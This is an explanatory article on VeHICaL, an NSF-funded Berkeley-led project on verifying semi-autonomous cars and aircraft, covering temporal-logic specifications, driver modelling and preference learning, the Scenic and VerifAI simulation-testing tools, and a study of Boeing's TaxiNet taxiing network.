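# VeHICaL: the NSF Frontier project on verified semi-autonomous systems

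## The project and its plan for verified AI

VeHICaL (Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems) was a research project on cars and aircraft that share control with people. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded it from 2016 to 2023. Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, led it, with partners at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Typical examples are a car that holds its lane until the driver takes the wheel and a drone that flies itself until its operator steps in. The investigators called such a machine a human cyber-physical system (h-CPS), meaning a computer-controlled physical system that operates together with a human. They wanted mathematical assurance that the whole system, including the person, would behave safely.

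Verifying a semi-autonomous car is difficult. Nobody has equations for a driver, who may be reading a text message when the car hands back control. The car also usually detects pedestrians and other vehicles with a neural network, a program whose millions of internal numbers come from training on labelled pictures. Engineers never write a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so there is none to check.

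### Verification as a question with three inputs

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and checking whether it does. Chip designers use them routinely. In a set of lecture slides, Seshia split the field into specification (what the system must and must not do), verification (why it meets the specification, or fails to) and synthesis (how to build it so that it does). Verification needs three things to work on:

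- S, a model of the system;
- E, a model of its environment;
- Φ, the specification, a precise statement of required behaviour.

Verification checks whether S, running in E, satisfies Φ. The answer is either yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, with a counterexample showing a run where S violates Φ.

Seshia and his co-authors most often use the example of a car with automatic emergency braking. S has to cover the braking controller, the physics of the car, the camera and the neural network that interprets its images. E has to cover the road and everyone on it, including the car's own driver. Φ is something like "keep a safe distance from every object". All three are hard to write down, and a proof that the system satisfies Φ holds only for the models of S and E it uses. If E leaves out pedestrians who turn round halfway across the road, the proof doesn't cover how the car responds to them.

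Engineers often write Φ in temporal logic, a notation for requirements over time with operators such as "always" and "eventually". One version, signal temporal logic (STL), handles real-valued quantities and real time limits, so it can express a rule like "always stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian". It also lets an engineer grade a run with a number, the robustness score, which is positive when the run satisfies the rule and negative when it violates it. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a driving benchmark from Seshia's group and Iowa State University, give the standard definition, which builds up from small pieces. Each basic condition gets a margin, here the distance minus 2.5. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, "eventually" takes the maximum over time, and "always" takes the minimum. For the pedestrian rule, with d(t) the distance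 at time t, that gives:

score = minimum over t of (d(t) − 2.5)

Suppose a simulator records distances of 6.0, 3.4, 2.2 and 4.0 m as the car goes by. The margins are 3.5, 0.9, −0.3 and 1.5 m. The score is the smallest margin, −0.3, so the car broke the rule by 30 cm. A run whose closest approach is 3.1 m scores 0.6.

Engineers using the logic still have to make some awkward choices. Because "always" keeps only the worst moment, a car that passes a pedestrian once at 2.2 m and a car that trails one at 2.2 m for a full minute get the same score, −0.3. For their rules on clearance from other vehicles, Chang and colleagues therefore also tried adding up the violations over the whole run, and they note that this can reverse which of two runs looks better. They also changed their rule about staying on the drivable surface. They had measured the violation by how much of the car's area lay outside,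 but that area stops growing once the whole car is off the road, however far it then goes, so they added a term for distance.

A score is more useful than a yes or no because a computer can use it to guide a search. In falsification, the computer picks a setting of the environment (where the pedestrian starts, how fast they walk, how low the sun is), runs the simulation, computes the score, and uses it to choose the next setting. A drop from 0.6 to 0.2 suggests the search is getting closer to a failure, and a score below zero means it has found a counterexample. If the score never falls below zero, the engineer has evidence that the car is safe, and it can be good evidence. It isn't proof, because a different search, a larger budget or another simulator might still find a failure.

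A car with a computer in it mixes continuous motion with discrete switching. The general verification problem for such systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance. Even for linear systems of this kind, the simple question of whether the system can ever reach a given state is undecidable.

### The award and the people

NSF made the award in September 2016. It was worth $4.6 million over five years, according to TerraSwarm Research Center's *TerraSwarm PIs Sanjit Seshia and Richard Murray Receive NSF "Frontier" Award* (2016). "Frontier" is a category within NSF's programme on cyber-physical systems. It covers requests of $1 million to $7 million over four or five years, for problems that a set of smaller projects could not solve, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Frontiers Projects*, a page on the programme's community website. Berkeley's share was $3.59 million, according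 to Grantome, a database of research grants, leaving about $1 million for Caltech and Chapel Hill together. The original end date was August 2021. It moved to August 2022 and then to August 2023, the date given in *VeHICaL*, a late one-page summary of the project by Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues.

The 2016 announcement named seven investigators. Björn Hartmann of Berkeley, who works on human-computer interaction, had joined them by the following autumn. Seshia works on formal methods. Claire Tomlin and Shankar Sastry at Berkeley and Richard Murray at Caltech are control theorists. Ruzena Bajcsy at Berkeley works on robotics and perception, and Cynthia Sturton at Chapel Hill works on security and privacy. Thomas Griffiths, a cognitive scientist, was at Berkeley when the project began and later moved to Princeton.

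The project had four thrusts: formalisms for modelling human cyber-physical systems (h-CPS); computational techniques for learning, verification and control; the design and validation of sensors and human-machine interfaces; and trials on semi-autonomous vehicles. Co-design linked these thrusts. It is the idea that one team should design the controller and the human interface together, from shared models and with requirements on the whole system.

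The case for co-design is clearest when a car hands control to its driver. Suppose an engineer proves a lane-keeping controller safe on the assumption that the driver takes over within four seconds of a warning. Whether drivers can do that depends on the warning, which another team usually designs. *VeHICaL* (Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2017), a set of slides for that year's annual meeting, shows the problem in a diagram. The human operator and the autonomous controller each propose a command to a "mixed-initiative supervisor", and a question mark labels the command it sends to the vehicle. The investigators wanted requirements for that switching logic, the interface and privacy, as well as the usual ones for the controller. The slides for the next year's meeting, also titled *VeHICaL* (Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), still list effective sharing of control first among the major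 unsolved problems.

### Five challenges

The project's companion document, "Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence", is slightly older than the award. Seshia, Sastry and Dorsa Sadigh, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, released it in July 2016, revised it until 2020, and published a reworked version, *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, in the July 2022 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. They define verified AI as the goal of designing AI systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" against mathematically specified requirements. They identify five obstacles to this goal, and up to 2020 they paired each with one broad principle. In 2022 they divided each obstacle into three parts, gave each part its own principle, and mapped how the fifteen principles depend on one another.

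**Modelling the environment.** In classical verification, the analyst lets the environment do anything within stated limits and checks whether the system still behaves correctly. This fails on a road because if the surrounding cars may do anything that cars can do, some combination always ends in a crash, and the tool reports bugs that no engineer can act on. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry propose using probability distributions wherever someone can estimate them and unrestricted behaviour elsewhere, which is the thinking behind Scenic, the group's programming language for describing traffic scenes. They want models of human behaviour to keep learning from data, both before and after the vehicle goes into use. To handle objects and agents that nobody thought to include, they suggest working backwards from the system to the assumptions it needs, and having the vehicle check those assumptions as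 it drives.

**Writing the specification.** No one can define "pedestrian" in logic, so no one can state formally that a network recognises pedestrians correctly. The plan is to specify the whole vehicle's behaviour and derive from that what the network has to get right. For example, if the vehicle must keep a minimum distance from other objects, failing to detect a parked car far down the road may do no harm, while the same mistake at close range may cause a collision. Analysts can then concentrate on the mistakes that could make the vehicle violate its specification. The plan also calls for specifications that combine true-or-false rules with graded ones, as the robustness score does. Machine learning engineers often have only labelled examples to show what they want, so the plan includes algorithms that infer a formal specification from data.

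The learned components are hard to model because they are so large. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels holds 1.8 million values, each with 256 levels, so the number of possible inputs is 256 to the power 1.8 million. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry worked with networks of up to 60 million parameters. Much of the research on verifying networks examines whether tiny changes to pixels can flip the output. They would rather vary semantic features, the meaningful properties of a scene, such as the time of day or the colour of a car. There are far fewer of these features than pixel values, and an engineer can learn from a failure that depends on the time of day. This approach requires a renderer, a program that turns a list of features into a picture, so the conclusions depend on how faithful its pictures are.

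Verification of hardware and software advanced rapidly once fast general-purpose solvers arrived, and AI systems need new computational engines. One task for these engines is generating data. In control improvisation, a generator must produce examples that always obey a hard constraint (cars sit on the road), mostly obey a soft one (the scene resembles real traffic), and are random enough not to repeat themselves. Another task is breaking a large system into components. Engineers normally do this with assume-guarantee contracts, which state that a component will behave in a given way if its surroundings meet given assumptions. But a contract is a specification, and the perception network has none, so one proposal is to infer a partial specification from analysis of the whole system.

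**Correct-by-construction design.** Ideally, the design process would yield only correct systems, so nobody would need to verify a finished one. One approach is to pair a learning algorithm with an oracle, such as a falsifier that finds counterexamples for it to learn from. Another is to work out a safe envelope in advance and let the learning algorithm tune the controller only inside it. However, an earlier version of the paper called building AI systems correct by construction "difficult, if not impossible" in many settings, including autonomous driving, its main application. The 2022 version says there will always be environments in which no provable guarantee exists. The last principle is therefore run-time assurance, which means monitoring the system in operation and switching to a simpler, verified fallback when its assumptions or safety margin fail.

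The five challenges overlap. The group matches its publications to the challenges on the website BerkeleyLearnVerify, where one line of work by Tommaso Dreossi and colleagues, on falsifying systems with learned components, appears under three of them: specification, modelling and computational engines.

### How much "verified" means

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry use "verified" more broadly than "proved". They count as formal methods any technique that uses some aspect of formal specification, verification or synthesis. They expressly include simulation-based checking of hardware and model-based testing of software, because a formal model or specification guides the tests. By that standard, a falsification run on a driving simulator is formal verification even if it doesn't end in a proof. This usage is common in chip design, and they are open about it. In an earlier version of their paper, they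 wrote that when problems are undecidable, one must either find easier classes of problem that are still realistic or settle for "incomplete or unsound" methods.

Still, it doesn't quite match the way the investigators described VeHICaL to NSF. The award abstract and the late project summary both refer to "provable guarantees" on systems with humans in the loop, while the agenda's goal is assurances that are "ideally provable". Most of the group's work on learned perception meets the second standard but not the first, so it matters whether the researchers proved each result, tested it, or measured it on people.

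The agenda began as a white paper for a 2016 workshop on safety and control for AI. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry called their view complementary to that of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper from the same year by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed ways that machine learning systems could cause accidents, including unintended side effects and the gaming of a reward. Both papers cover safe exploration, the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without doing anything dangerous. Amodei and colleagues also worried a good deal about objectives that fail to capture what the designer wants. Most of the plan by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry concerns what to do after writing down a requirement, which is the usual first step in their field. They grant that writing requirements is itself hard for AI, and propose to learn some of them from people.

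### Teaching, industry and other money

The grant also paid for teaching. Hartmann started a design course called "Reimagining Mobility", which later involved Ford's Greenfield Labs, and Bajcsy started an undergraduate course on robotic manipulation and interaction. The project supplied instructors, funding and modules on self-driving cars to Girls in Engineering, a Berkeley summer programme for middle-school girls. The modules used small toy robots called Ozobots. By September 2017, two of that year's Berkeley doctoral graduates had moved to Stanford, Sadigh as an assistant professor and Katherine Driggs-Campbell as a postdoctoral researcher. *CPS*, a later set of slides by Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, lists further posts for the project's graduates at the University of Illinois, UC Santa Cruz, Princeton, Waymo and the Toyota Research Institute.

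The project held two industry workshops in its first year and advised the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, on test cases for autonomous vehicles. Its researchers worked with the motoring organisation AAA and the electronics company LG on track tests. They also worked with Boeing, applying VerifAI, the group's toolkit for finding failures, to a neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft.

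Little of this work was VeHICaL's alone. An earlier version of the verified-AI paper acknowledges four NSF grants (one of them VeHICaL's), a doctoral fellowship and the TerraSwarm centre. The 2022 version acknowledges NSF, the US defence research agency DARPA, the Semiconductor Research Corporation and several industry sponsors. *ScenicRules*, which builds on Scenic and VerifAI, came out more than two years after the VeHICaL award ended. Its funding sources include DARPA's TIAMAT programme, Nissan (through iCyPhy, a Berkeley centre that works with industry) and three NSF grants, none of them VeHICaL's.

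## Experiments with people: predicting drivers and learning what they want

People make up much of a car's environment, so verifying the car requires some model of what they will do. Most of VeHICaL's driving work used a reward function, which scores each way of driving by how well it suits the driver. The researchers assumed that drivers mostly choose high-scoring actions, and tried to learn the scores by watching people drive and asking them questions.

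### A car that probes other drivers

In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and the Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan used this model to plan the actions of an autonomous car that shares the road with one human driver. CPS-VO lists the paper under VeHICaL's award number, but the paper's acknowledgements name other grants.

The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars. The researchers learned the weights through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain recorded driving. The reward also depends on a hidden trait φ, here whether the driver is attentive or distracted. To model a distracted driver, the researchers reduced the learned weight for avoiding collisions rather than fitting the model to distracted people.

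If x is the state of the road, u_R the autonomous car's actions and u_H the human's, then

P(u_H | x, u_R, φ) ∝ exp(R_H(x, u_R, u_H; φ))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". An action worth one unit more reward is about 2.7 times as likely. The car holds a belief b, a probability for each value of φ, and updates it after seeing what the driver does:

b_new(φ) ∝ b_old(φ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, φ)

The planner's own reward has two parts:

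r_R = H(b_old) − H(b_new) + λ · r_goal

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fifty-fifty belief and 0 for certainty. The first part therefore rewards the planner for learning about the driver. The second rewards it for driving well, including avoiding collisions, and λ sets the balance between the two. The researchers chose λ by experiment.

Here is one update with invented numbers. The car starts with b(attentive) = 0.5 and nudges towards the next lane, where the driver can brake or hold speed. Suppose braking is worth 2.2 more than holding speed to an attentive driver. The odds of braking are e^2.2, about 9 to 1, so the probability is 0.9. Suppose holding speed is worth 1.4 more to a distracted driver, who then brakes with probability 0.2. The new belief that the driver is attentive is:

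- after braking, (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82;
- after holding speed, (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.11.

The car's uncertainty about which kind of driver it faces falls from 1 bit to 0.68 or 0.50 bits, depending on the driver's reaction, for an average gain of 0.40 bits. If the car had stayed in its lane, both kinds of driver would have driven much as before, and the car would have learned almost nothing.

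The real planner handles continuous steering and acceleration. It computes how each type of driver would best respond to a candidate path, then adjusts the path to raise the expected reward. The car drives one step, and the planner starts again. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers assumed that the driver can foresee the car's path over the next few moments and responds to it without trying to influence the car.

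### Two studies in a simulator

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) had already used predicted reactions to influence drivers. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives the details. Ten licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. In control runs, the car's reward covered ordinary goals like speed and avoiding collisions, and the other runs added a term for some effect on the driver. The car merged in front of drivers to slow them down, blocked two lanes to push them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them. All the effects were statistically significant, though the drivers didn't follow the predicted paths exactly.

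The information-gathering study had eight participants, aged 21 to 26, in a similar simulator. Each drove attentively in some runs and played a game on a phone in others. They encountered a passive car, which only observed them, and an active one, which nudged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection. Averaged over both cars, the software's estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The active car's estimates were more accurate in both cases. It also backed off from distracted drivers, for instance by returning to its own lane.

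The probes drew different reactions from attentive and distracted drivers, both among real people and among simulated drivers who follow the model by construction. But eight people are too few to show how often a probe would go wrong on a road. If a method worked on eight out of eight randomly chosen drivers, the 95% confidence limit would still allow a failure rate of 31%. These volunteers were also all young, and they drove in a simulator, where a crash couldn't hurt them.

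Sadigh and colleagues had not tested whether people would tolerate being probed. They also assumed that the trait stays fixed, though they acknowledged that a defensive driver might turn aggressive when a car keeps nudging in. Both studies involved one human driver at a time. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) applies the same idea to groups.

### When the driver doesn't fit the model

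A guarantee that relies on a model of human behavior fails when the model is wrong. In the poster for *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, a planner that treats the other driver as a moving obstacle waits and merges behind. The interactive planner merges ahead because its model predicts that the driver will brake. If the driver doesn't brake, the car should have waited.

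The model may also misrepresent distraction. It treats a distracted driver as caring less about a crash, when the driver may simply not have seen the car. Richer models would help, but *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), an overview of this line of work, warns that they make real-time planning harder.

Claire Tomlin's group responded by letting the robot's confidence in the model rise and fall. The project slides by Seshia and colleagues give the formula, in which Q is the value of an action to the person, θ holds the parameters of the person's goals, and β is the confidence:

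P(u_H | x_H; θ, β) ∝ exp(β · Q(x_H, u_H; θ))

In the invented example, one option is worth 2.2 more than the other. The better option has probability 0.9 when β is 1, but only 0.55 when β is 0.1, and at β = 0 the two are equally likely. When a person does something that had a low predicted probability, β falls, the predictions spread out, and the robot keeps a wider distance. The group tried the approach on hardware and in a large simulation with several robots and people. The robot becomes more cautious only after some surprising behaviour, so the approach offers less protection against someone who acts as predicted until the last second.

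Sadigh took a different approach and checked whether a controller would survive errors of a given size. Suppose that the learned reward R_H never differs from the driver's true reward by more than δ. The task is to find the human actions that do the most damage, given that some true reward within that limit would lead a driver to choose them. Searching over every such reward looks hopeless, but Sadigh proved that it is enough to search the actions for which

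R_H(action) > R_H(predicted best action) − 2δ

The factor of 2 arises because the learned model may score the driver's actual choice up to δ too low and the predicted choice up to δ too high. If the predicted action scores 10 and δ is 1, the search covers every action that scores above 8.

To set the bound δ, Sadigh's method asks people which of two trajectories they prefer, fits a distribution to the model's errors, and takes a quantile of that distribution. Some errors will therefore exceed δ. Sadigh also notes that people may not drive the way they say they prefer.

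McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) studied the opposite misunderstanding, in which a human supervisor misjudges the robot. Control engineers can compute a safe set, the states from which a robot can still avoid an obstacle. A robot that uses the whole set may turn so late that its supervisor thinks it hasn't detected the obstacle and takes over needlessly. In their user study, as Seshia and colleagues outline it, people got used to the robots, then intervened when they saw danger, and finally worked with robots as a team. The researchers used the interventions to infer the margin each person perceived as safe, then had the robots avoid obstacles by that margin, and false alarms fell. This method makes a robot easier to supervise, but it doesn't help when a car mispredicts a driver's behaviour.

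### Asking people which drive they prefer

Recorded driving shows how people drive, which may not be how they want a car to drive them. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, therefore showed people two trajectories and asked which they preferred. Both trajectories started from the same scene, and the other car moved the same way in each.

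The reward is again a weighted sum, w · Φ(ξ), where ξ is a trajectory, Φ(ξ) lists its scores on five features (road edges, lane keeping, speed, heading and distance from the other car), and w holds the person's weights. At the start, every w inside a ball of radius 1 is equally likely. Each question offers two trajectories, A and B, and a plane through the ball's centre separates the weights that favour A from those that favour B. If the person picks A, the weights that favour B become less likely but not impossible, since people sometimes answer carelessly.

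The algorithm picks the question whose less informative answer would remove the most volume from the ball. In practice, this is the question whose answer is hardest to predict. If the software gives A a 90% chance, the answer "A" removes only 10% of the volume, while a question with even odds removes half whichever answer comes back. The algorithm constructs each pair by searching over steering and acceleration. Sadigh proved that choosing questions one at a time in this way removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy if the algorithm can ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For 95% of the volume, that is three times as many. The proof does not account for errors from sampling or from the search.

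In simulations with a made-up user whose true weights the researchers knew, the method got closer to those weights than random questions or a fixed library of questions did. In the study with people, each participant answered ten questions, starting from a shared set of reference weights, and then rated trajectories on a seven-point scale. Participants tended to prefer the trajectory from their learned weights to ones from altered weights. But most ended up with very similar weights, so the study didn't show that people could use the method to personalise a car. Sadigh blamed the similarity on the features and the simulator. The shared starting point and the small number of questions may also have contributed.

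Later work addressed both the features and the questions. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), Katz, Maleki and colleagues added a feature that a neural network learns from the answers. This predicted choices better than the hand-written features alone and gave distinct results for each user. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out that the questions that look best for reducing uncertainty can be very hard to answer. For example, a question about two nearly identical drives splits the predictions evenly, but the answer gives the researcher no information.

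### Learning a rule instead of a reward

Some of what people want depends on what happened earlier, which a reward based only on the current state cannot capture. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017; appeared at NeurIPS 2018) illustrates this with a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot must reach a yellow tile to recharge and never touch red, which is lava. If it steps on blue, which is water, it must dry off on brown before it goes to yellow.

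The same yellow tile should therefore score well for a dry robot and badly for a wet one. A designer who knows the rule can add "wet" to the state, but a learner that doesn't yet know which past events matter would have to store the whole history, and the number of states grows exponentially with the length of that history.

Rewards caused problems even without the water. The researchers learned a reward for "recharge and avoid lava" that produced a sensible path. When they removed one charging tile, the same reward sent the robot through the lava, because that route now had the higher total. A specification accepts or rejects a whole path, so joining two of them with "and" doesn't require weighing recharging against avoiding lava.

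To score a candidate rule, let p be the share of the N demonstrations that satisfy it, and q the probability that random moves would:

score = N · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The method discards any rule with p below q, on the assumption that the demonstrator does better than chance. Suppose each of five demonstrations satisfies two rules. Random moves satisfy the first rule 90% of the time and the second 2% of the time, so the first scores 0.5 and the second 19.6. The second scores higher because the demonstrator is unlikely to have obeyed it by accident.

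In the test, the robot already had rules for recharging and avoiding lava. From five demonstrations and 930 candidates, the program recovered the exact missing rule, which concerned drying off, in about 95 seconds. This was a single worked example without participants, and the result depends heavily on the choice of candidates. The score favours the strictest rule that fits, so a rule allowing only the five demonstrated paths would have won had it been on the list. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) later presented a related method whose running time grows polynomially with task length, compared with exponentially for a naive version.

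### How far the co-design went

In 2018, Seshia and colleagues still considered verifiable interface design, integrated with control design, a major unsolved problem. The project did produce separate studies of drowsy drivers, aids for cyclists and annoying cabin noise.

The project came closest to co-design with the "perception hand-off", which Seshia and colleagues present as a main result in their late project summary. *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*, by Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues, considers a car that keeps driving but asks its driver to identify an object it can't recognise. The car can also ask questions it doesn't need answered, to keep the driver alert.

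The experiment ran as a ten-minute web game with 39 participants because of COVID-19. A new object appeared on the road every ten seconds, and players had four seconds to label the ones the car asked about. For part of the game they also did arithmetic as a distraction, which slowed their answers by 364 milliseconds on average and cut correct answers by 7%. When an alertness question came immediately before the real one, distracted players answered 154 milliseconds, or about 7%, faster. A car at 30 metres per second covers 4.6 metres in that time. The alertness questions had no significant effect on players without the distraction, and did not significantly improve accuracy.

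The researchers then fitted a model in which the driver's attention can change over time, whereas the 2016 model treated it as a fixed trait, and used the new model to compute when to ask extra questions. In simulation, the resulting policy raised correct answers from 92.8% to 98.2%, with fewer than one extra question for each real one. But the simulated driver was the fitted model itself, and the extra questions hadn't significantly improved accuracy among the real players, so the gain is a prediction that still needs to be tested on people. The team was planning such a test. Pant and colleagues left the formal design of the interface outside the paper's scope, along with how the car should act on the driver's answer.

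## Testing in simulation: Scenic, VerifAI and the Boeing taxiing study

A car has to detect pedestrians before it can predict what they will do, but nobody can formally specify what detecting a pedestrian means, a problem already noted in the verified-AI agenda. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveys the properties that engineers can state for a neural network. For instance, tiny changes to an image should not change the network's answer, and a network that approves loans should not reject one applicant while accepting a poorer but otherwise identical one. None of these properties defines a pedestrian, so VeHICaL's researchers followed the agenda's plan. They specified how the whole vehicle should behave, tested it in simulation, and used the failures to work out which perception errors matter.

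### Harmful and harmless mistakes

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, start with two imaginary networks, one always right and the other always wrong. They simulate the car with each network from many starting speeds and distances. If the car is safe even with the wrong network, perception errors do no harm. If it crashes even with the right one, the cause is elsewhere in the system. The remaining cases, where the car is safe with the right network but crashes with the wrong one, form the "region of uncertainty", and the search for images that cause perception errors can concentrate there.

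Their example is a car with automatic emergency braking that approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph, from up to 60 m away. Radar measures the distance within 30 m, so the camera and its network matter only beyond that. The researchers varied the other vehicle's distance, its sideways position and the brightness of the image. The image classifier AlexNet tended to miss a vehicle near the middle of the road in a dim image. When the car started 40 m away at 25 mph, that mistake led to a crash. When it started 45 m away at the same speed, it avoided a collision despite a mistake by the network. A second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a vehicle less than 5 m away, but this made no difference because the radar covered that range.

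In another test, the car had to brake for cows. The network was right on 95% of the images held back from its training. The researchers then varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the picture, found images that the network got wrong, and ran simulations with some of them. The car hit the cow in most of those runs, despite the network's high average accuracy on the held-back images.

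Both searches varied semantic features rather than pixels, which also keeps the failures realistic. A driver will meet a dim road with a car in the middle, but a camera is unlikely to record by chance the carefully chosen noise that a pixel-level attack typically adds. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* by Seshia, Jha and Dreossi (2020) builds on this idea. The 2018 survey also turns it into a property that can be tested once someone decides which scenes and which outputs count as similar. If s and s′ are similar scenes, R is the renderer that turns a scene into a picture, and f is the network, then f(R(s)) should be similar to f(R(s′)).

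### A scene written as a program

Scenic lets an engineer describe a family of scenes in a few lines of code. Daniel Fremont, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues published the first paper on it in 2019, according to Scenic's documentation. The program below adapts an example from *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models that write Scenic programs. The program's last line uses a form of constraint described in *VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026), a paper on a testing system from Saitama University in Japan.

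```
param map = localPath('Town04.xodr')
model scenic.simulators.carla.model
param weather = 'ClearNoon'
ego = new Car
other = new Car at ego offset by Range(-5, 5) @ Range(7, 12)
require[0.8] (distance to other) < 10
```

The first line loads a road map. The second loads definitions of objects such as cars and lanes for CARLA, a driving simulator, and the third fixes the weather. The fourth creates the car under test, which Scenic calls the ego. The line gives no position, so Scenic picks one at random.

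The fifth line puts another car up to 5 m to the left or right of the ego and 7 to 12 m ahead. The @ sign combines the sideways and forward distances into one position. The last line requires the two cars to be less than 10 m apart with a probability of at least 0.8. Without the "[0.8]", Scenic would discard any scene that broke this condition and draw another.

Each run of the program produces a different scene. An engineer can also specify behaviours, such as a car following its lane and braking hard when something in the lane comes within 10 m.

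"Range" draws a new random number for each test, regardless of earlier results. Replacing it with "VerifaiRange" lets VerifAI choose the number based on those results.

### How VerifAI looks for failures

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a loop with four parts. A sampler picks a value for each semantic feature. A simulator runs the scene with the real control software and neural network. A monitor computes the run's robustness score. If the run violates the specification, its features go into an error table, with one row per counterexample, and the loop starts again.

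Passive samplers ignore the scores. The simplest is random sampling. Halton sampling spreads its points more evenly by filling the largest gaps. For a single feature running from 0 to 1, it can try 1/2, then 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on. Active samplers use the scores. Cross-entropy sampling shifts its probabilities towards the kinds of scene that have scored badly, and Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the score and uses it to choose the next test. Active samplers are good at finding many similar failures quickly, while passive samplers are good at finding varied failures.

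In the main demonstration, a broken-down car and some traffic cones block the road. The car under test keeps to its lane until its neural network estimates that the cones are less than 15 m away, then changes lane. VerifAI could vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down car, and the cruising speed and reaction time of the car under test. It found that the network missed the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, so the car under test started changing lane too late and crashed.

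The slides *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) show another failure in the same scenario, in which the network estimated the distance as 14.5 m when it was 30 m. Seshia suggests either retraining the network on the images it got wrong or redesigning the controller so that it no longer assumes such accurate distances. Testing the network alone would have revealed the error, but not that the controller relied on the estimate being accurate.

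### TaxiNet

The group's most thorough published test of this approach used TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing feeds a neural network, which estimates the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading. A hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the plane always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

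In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues connected VerifAI to the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they couldn't target known gaps in the training data. Their Scenic program varied the plane's distance along the runway, sideways position and heading, as well as the cloud type, amount of rain and time of day. The plane could start up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30° off course. Since a plane that starts 8 m away has already broken Boeing's rule, most of the experiments used a weaker one, which required the plane to get within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

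In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this weaker rule 55.2% of the time. In 9.1% of runs, the plane left the runway.

These rates are for the mix of conditions chosen in the Scenic program, including how often a bad starting position or heavy cloud occurs, so they aren't estimates of how often TaxiNet would fail at an airport. No number of successful runs can prove that a system can't fail in the simulator, though a single failed run shows that it can. If all 4,000 runs had succeeded, the 95% confidence limit would still have allowed about one failure in 1,300 runs, even for the same mix and simulator. An active sampler gives no such limit, because it chooses its own mix of scenes.

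#### Why the plane went off course

The results suggested several causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also steered the plane off the runway in runs that started about 1,350 to 1,500 m along, where a second runway crosses and interrupts the painted markings.

A third pattern was harder to explain, because performance on clear days was erratic in the afternoon, when the runway was bright and easy to see. The researchers noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they fixed the plane's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, first with shadows and then with X-Plane's shadows switched off. The fluctuations disappeared without shadows. This is stronger evidence than the original pattern, because only the shadows differed between the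 two sets of runs.

To find out whether the network or the controller caused the failures, the researchers repeated the failed runs using the plane's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The plane met the rule every time, so all of those failures came from the network.

#### Retraining

The researchers then trained new networks, each on as many images as the original. For one, they drew random scenes from the same Scenic program, and for another, they used Halton sampling. For a third, they raised the share of images taken on the stretch around the intersection from 20% to 50%, and the share taken on the first 400 m of runway from 20% to 35%.

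| Network | Met the rule | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New random images | 82% | 3.9% |
| New images, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of difficult stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the gain came from a more varied training set. The new random images made performance steady throughout the day. The extra images of difficult stretches helped at the intersection, although the plane still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. The network trained on them did worse than the other two new networks on the rest of the runway.

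Fremont and colleagues state that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet was a prototype not intended for deployment. The comparison also favours the new networks, because their training images came from the same simulator as the tests, and those in the random set came from the same program. The study shows that the tools can find a fault, identify its cause and reduce it in simulation, but not whether the improvement carries over to real runways.

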